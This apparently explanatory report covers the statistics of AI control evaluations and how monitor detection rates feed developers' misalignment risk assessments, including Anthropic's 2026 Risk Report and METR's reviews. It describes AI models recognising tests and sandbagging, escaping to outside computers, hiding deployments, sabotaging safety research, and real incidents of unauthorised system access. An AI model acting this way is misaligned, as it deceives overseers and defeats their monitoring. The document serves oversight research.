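Miller recommends that evaluators report the standard error and the number of questions beside each score, and the number of clusters when questions are related. To compare two models, Miller recommends first calculating the difference between their scores on each question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. The same method would work for comparing two monitors on the same attacks. If the monitors' results have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, comparing them attack by attack halves the variance of the difference.

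*evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, warns that when a model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes tasks from runs when evaluating agents. It estimates an agent's success rate on each task from repeated attempts, then averages the rates across tasks.

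*APEX-Agents* (2026) ran each agent eight times on each of 480 tasks and calculated a pass rate for every task. To get a confidence interval for an agent's average pass rate, it drew 480 tasks at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and averaged their pass rates. It repeated this 10,000 times and calculated the interval from the spread of the averages. Drawing whole tasks instead of single runs kept the eight runs of each task together, so they didn't count as independent evidence.

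The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, has begun to issue similar advice. NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Executive Gov reports that NIST asks evaluators in the draft to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what a test was designed to measure. In another NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models, which can estimate each question's difficulty and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source.

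### The gap between a test and real use

Error bars cover the random variation between runs, but not the differences between a test and real use. One such difference is the choice of attacks, which strongly affected the miss rate in AISI's November 2026 comparison. Running the same attacks more times would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't make the attacks more like a real attacker's.

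The model playing the attacker may also recognise that it is in a test. Section 2.16.3 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is titled "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers its methods for measuring this awareness imperfect, so models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. The company also warns that models could "sandbag", or deliberately perform worse than they can in a test.

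More recent evidence also supports this. OpenAI reported that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (3 December 2026).

In a control evaluation, the red team makes the model attack, so the main concern is how hard the model tries. Suppose 33% of attacks would go unnoticed if the model did its best, but in a quarter of test runs it recognises the test, makes a careless attempt and gets caught. The measured rate would be about 25%. With 1,000 independent runs, the 95% interval would be 22% to 28%, which excludes the true 33%. More runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. An AI monitor might also recognise a test and examine actions more carefully than it would in daily use.

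Testers can look in the records for signs that the attacker recognised the test, and calculate how much this could have changed the measured rate. Suppose 250 of 1,000 attacks (25%) go unnoticed, and the attacker seems to have recognised the test in 100 of the 750 that the monitor detected. Leaving out those 100 gives 250 of 900, or 28%. If all 100 would have gone unnoticed had the attacker made a serious attempt, the rate would be 35%. But this calculation covers only runs in which the attacker's awareness was visible. In a study from July 2026, Anthropic researchers chose their main examples from runs in which the model never mentioned being in an evaluation, and cautioned that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

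More realistic tests should reduce the problem. Kumari reports that Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from records of real internal work and gives them realistic infrastructure. Anthropic also plans to keep using evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as results from monitoring models after deployment.

Evidence from real use, like the fraud records, leaves out the cases that nobody noticed. AISI estimated the miss rate of a monitor that detects cheating by testing it on examples that people had identified by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. If the examples people find are also the easiest for a monitor to notice, the true miss rate is higher than the estimate.

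A measured detection chance can also go out of date. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A detection chance measured on one model may therefore be too high for its successor, and the red team would have to measure it again.

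## How do such estimates enter developers' risk assessments?

A control evaluation assumes that the model attacks, so developers who want to know the overall risk also have to estimate how likely an attack is. The full calculation multiplies three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(able to complete it | attempt) × P(nobody stops it | attempt and able)

In the earlier five-step example, each step has a 20% chance of detection and, if unnoticed, a 90% chance of working. An uninterrupted attacker would complete all five steps 59% of the time, and the safeguards would miss all five 33% of the time. If the model has a 1% chance of attempting the attack, and any alarm comes in time to prevent harm, the chance of harm is 0.01 × 0.59 × 0.33, or about 0.19%.

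The control evaluation provides the 59% and the 33%, which multiply to give the 19% chance of completing the attack unnoticed. The 1% has to come from other evidence, such as the model's behaviour in tests and the record of earlier models.

If any one of the three probabilities were close to zero, a developer could ignore the other two. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes this traditional approach as having three pillars: capability, alignment and control. Anthropic found it inadequate for current models when writing its first such risk report in 2025. Without monitoring, the models could already "do a lot of quite scary things", so Anthropic couldn't rely on limited capability alone.

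### The argument in Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a detailed public example of such an argument. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, and its section on "misalignment in high-stakes settings" focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The concern is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, and so make serious harm more likely later.

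*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post on the argument, groups Anthropic's eight pathways to catastrophe into four pairs:

- A model could undermine safety research by withholding effort or by active sabotage.
- It could help future misaligned models by planting code or by corrupting their training data.
- It could escape control by copying itself to outside computers or by running undetected inside the company.
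- It could interfere with other AI developers or with major governments.

Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that its safeguards fail to prevent. It divides this total into five parts. Three cover misalignment that arises naturally and acts through the listed pathways: known misalignment, pervasive unknown misalignment (present across a wide range of situations), and context-dependent unknown misalignment (present only in particular situations). The other two cover unlisted pathways and deliberately engineered misalignment.

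For each of the first three parts, Anthropic multiplies three terms, which amount to the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm it would cause and the chance that the safeguards fail. A multi-step detection estimate belongs in the last of these. Eight claims support the ratings:

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Limited ability |
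| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Behaviour seen so far |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Behaviour of earlier models, training experiments and tests |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | The same evidence, and limited ability |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Detection and response |
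| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Detection and response |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | A search for other pathways |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Difficulty and lack of motive |

Only Claims 5 and 6 directly concern whether the safeguards would stop an attack. Anthropic is less confident in Claim 6, so the argument about pervasive misalignment relies mostly on Claim 3, that such misalignment probably doesn't exist.

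### Why covert capabilities matter most

"Covert capabilities" are a model's abilities to undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls Claim 1 the most important of the eight because several others treat the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that the model is safe, which is valid only if misbehaviour would have been visible.

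Bayes' theorem shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. If tests would reveal misalignment 90% of the time, with no false alarms, and they find nothing, the chance falls to 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1%. If the tests would reveal it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.07 / 0.97, or about 7%.

A model that can hide its intentions in tests may also be better at getting past monitors. The chance of an attempt and the chance that safeguards fail are then linked, and multiplying their averages understates the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities, with these consequences:

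| | With covert capabilities | Without them | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt | 5% | 0.1% | 0.59% |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 80% | 10% | 17% |

If the model can complete any attack that nobody stops, multiplying the two averages gives a 0.10% chance of harm. Calculating the two cases separately and adding them gives 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.41%, about four times as much. Nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case in which the model has covert capabilities. The formula at the start of this section avoids the error because it uses the probability that the safeguards fail *given an attempt*, which is 69% here, rather than the average of 17%.

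Claim 3 also relies on experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned. The resulting misbehaviour wasn't subtle, which suggests that natural misalignment on that scale would be easy to notice. But *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes this evidence as weak on its own and reports that Anthropic has had less confidence in it since the Hugging Face breach.

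Part of Claim 4 relies on how many things a model would have to get right to cause a catastrophe, which applies the multi-step calculation to ability instead of detection. Similar reasoning in Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) offered strong reassurance about harms that need long, reliable and undetected work, but less about one-off actions. This reassurance weakens as models become more reliable. If a model succeeds at each of 20 steps 90% of the time, it completes all of them 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it completes them 82% of the time.

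### How repeated attempts enter the argument

The part of Claim 5 closest to a multi-step estimate concerns reversible harms from Anthropic's internal use of its models. It excludes diffuse sandbagging, in which a model quietly puts less effort into safety research, because that is inherently hard to detect. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes a chain of four statements, each of which assumes the one before:

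1. A model that acts harmfully will probably do so many times.
2. Many of those attempts will probably happen where monitoring can see them.
3. Anthropic will probably detect at least one.
4. Having detected one, it will probably be able to prevent the catastrophe.

The calculation for the third statement has the same form as for a multi-step attack, with attempts in place of steps. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts, and monitoring covers half of them at random and detects 20% of those it covers. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of detection, so the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, if detections are independent. A model that tried only once would have a 90% chance of going undetected. If all the attempts look alike, the monitor may miss every one, however many there are.

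Late detection is acceptable in this argument because it covers only reversible harms. Anthropic makes a separate argument for irreversible threats, where it considers the likely pathways to be a model's escape to outside computers and a persistent hidden deployment inside the company. For these threats, the estimate must be based on the chance of timely detection rather than detection at any time.

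### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

In the "Sabotage" section of its February 2026 assessment, Anthropic began its argument with prior expectations and the results of its alignment tests. It rated the risk "very low". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Claude Mythos Preview in April, kept that rating but added that the risk was higher than for previous models. The August assessment raised the rating to "low".

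SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The company thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The cases show models causing real intrusions that nobody intended, but because the instructions were wrong, they aren't clear examples of a model secretly pursuing its own goals.

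An assessment can also depend on the quality of the search for incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts the first scan had not included. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage of that search. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

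The wider search provides much stronger evidence than the first scan because it covers many more transcripts. But finding all four known incidents is weak evidence of how many unknown ones it would miss. By the method in the previous section, four successes in four trials are consistent with a miss rate of up to 53% at 95% confidence. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, which may have made them easier to find.

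### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, and its reasons for agreeing with them have changed. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low because of experience with earlier models and the two models' limited capabilities.

In its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR based part of its confidence on the fact that the model had already been in use for weeks without a major incident.

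That record is useful evidence against frequent, obvious harm, but it can't show how often a model did something nobody noticed. The incident that Anthropic found in August involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It had happened in January, before METR's review, and nobody discovered it for seven months. It took place in a test and not in ordinary use, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer thezvi summarises METR's position as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

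A reviewer can doubt that the eight claims establish the conclusion and still accept it because of other evidence, as METR did in March. In that case, the reviewer's agreement supports the rating more than it supports the individual claims, and it doesn't confirm any particular detection estimate.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. Its response led to small wording changes and some clarifications, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

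METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&amp;D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. SiliconANGLE describes that threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress compared with before AI sped up the work. Anthropic had concluded that its models had not reached it, though with less confidence than before.

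### What happens when ratings are combined

Ratings such as "low" and "likely" can't be multiplied as probabilities can. The Sandia slides by Snell convert probabilities to ratings in five equal bands, from "very low" (up to 0.2) to "very high" (above 0.8). In the earlier example of six independent checks at 0.35 each, the overall rating is "low", although the combined detection chance of 0.92 falls in the "very high" band.

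The opposite error occurs when several conditions must all hold, because the overall rating then matches that of the least likely one. If three conditions each have a probability of 0.55, the overall rating is "medium", but the product of their probabilities is 0.17, which is "very low".

Some analysts have suggested better rules, in which two "low" checks make a "medium" and two "medium" checks make a "high". Six "low" checks then become three "medium" ones, and two of those make a "high", which is closer to 0.92 but still one band too low. For conditions that must all hold, two "mediums" make a "low", so three conditions at 0.55 also come out as "low", which is one band too high.

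Anthropic's chain of statements about repeated attempts is open to the second kind of error, since all four have to be true. If "probably" means 80% each time, the chance that all four are true is only 41%. To be 80% sure of the whole chain, Anthropic would need to be about 95% sure of each statement. The chance of preventing a catastrophe may be higher than 41%, however, because a model that tried only once might still be caught, and staff might discover the harm without help from the monitors.

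Adding risks causes a similar problem. If "low" covered anything below 1%, five separate "low" risks could add up to nearly 5%. Two organisations may also use the same word differently. On Sandia's scale, "low" means 20% to 40%, but almost nobody would call that a low chance of catastrophe.

### The case for words

A numerical risk estimate can make a guess look like a measurement. A red team can run 1,000 attacks to estimate how many go unnoticed, but developers can't repeat the next few years to count how often a model attempts a catastrophe. In the example at the start of this section, the chance of unnoticed completion was 19%. If the chance of an attempt could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, the risk ranges from about 0.002% to 1.9%. Reporting only 0.19%, which assumes a 1% chance of an attempt, would hide that thousandfold range.

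In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers who have spent much of their careers on environmental risk object to "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophe. They want analysts to examine the pathways to harm and the assumptions and mathematics behind the estimates. They say they have no special expertise in AI, and they criticize forecasts of doom in general. But their criticism also applies to a developer's risk assessment if an estimate of the overall risk distracts from a weak assumption about one part of it.

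Describing a risk in words also helps a company reach a decision. Staff who cannot agree on whether a risk is 0.1% or 0.5% may agree that it is low and that the model needs closer monitoring.

The objection to false precision is more a reason to avoid single numbers than a reason to use words. A range of 0.002% to 1.9% shows the uncertainty and can still be used in a calculation. "Low" also covers a range, but readers have to guess its limits. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* welcomes Anthropic's attempt to formalise the risk but finds many of the arguments "hand-wavy".

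Whether a number or a word is better depends on where the estimate comes from. Detection chances, response times and rates of unnoticed completion come from experiments, so a developer can report them as numbers with confidence intervals. The chance that a model would attempt sabotage is mostly judgement, so a word is reasonable if the developer also gives the range it stands for. Replacing the measured numbers with words as well would lose information and prevent readers from checking whether the individual estimates support the overall rating.

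### How long an estimate stays valid

A risk assessment describes particular models on a particular date. METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days after the Risk Report's coverage date, and Anthropic publishes such reports only every three to six months. Developers may therefore be using newer models by the time outsiders finish checking the argument about the old ones.

In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that its assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope. This is reasonable for small updates, but Anthropic lists sudden changes in capabilities and behaviour as models scale among the limitations of its August assessment.

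On 2 December, AISI reported that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. It had warned in May 2026 that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened. Taylor and colleagues have since used AISI's pre-release tests of leading models to track the properties that make monitoring possible, and they report that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

Anthropic interpreted some of its results for Claude Mythos 5.1 as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that chain-of-thought monitoring was less effective in some tests for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi writes that, for now, monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

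Even a gradual decline would matter for long attacks. Suppose a monitor has a 20% chance of detecting each of ten steps, and each new model reduces that chance by a tenth:

| Model | Detection chance per step | Ten-step attacks unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The one tested | 20% | 11% |
| First successor | 18% | 14% |
| Second successor | 16.2% | 17% |
| Third successor | 14.6% | 21% |

After three new models, almost twice as many attacks would go unnoticed, even if no single change looked alarming. Better monitors could offset the decline, but the developer would have to test them against the new model to know.

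Weaker monitoring should also raise the estimated chance of an attempt. Anthropic infers good behaviour partly from the lack of observed misbehaviour, and that inference weakens as misbehaviour becomes harder to see. A developer that updated only its detection estimate would underestimate the chance of an attempt.

A change in the monitor, the audit budget or the agent's access is also a reason to repeat the measurements. Testers could start by rerunning a small set of attacks from the original evaluation. With 100 runs, an increase in unnoticed attacks from 11% to 21% would be hard to distinguish from chance, so finding no clear increase in such a small sample wouldn't justify keeping the old estimate.
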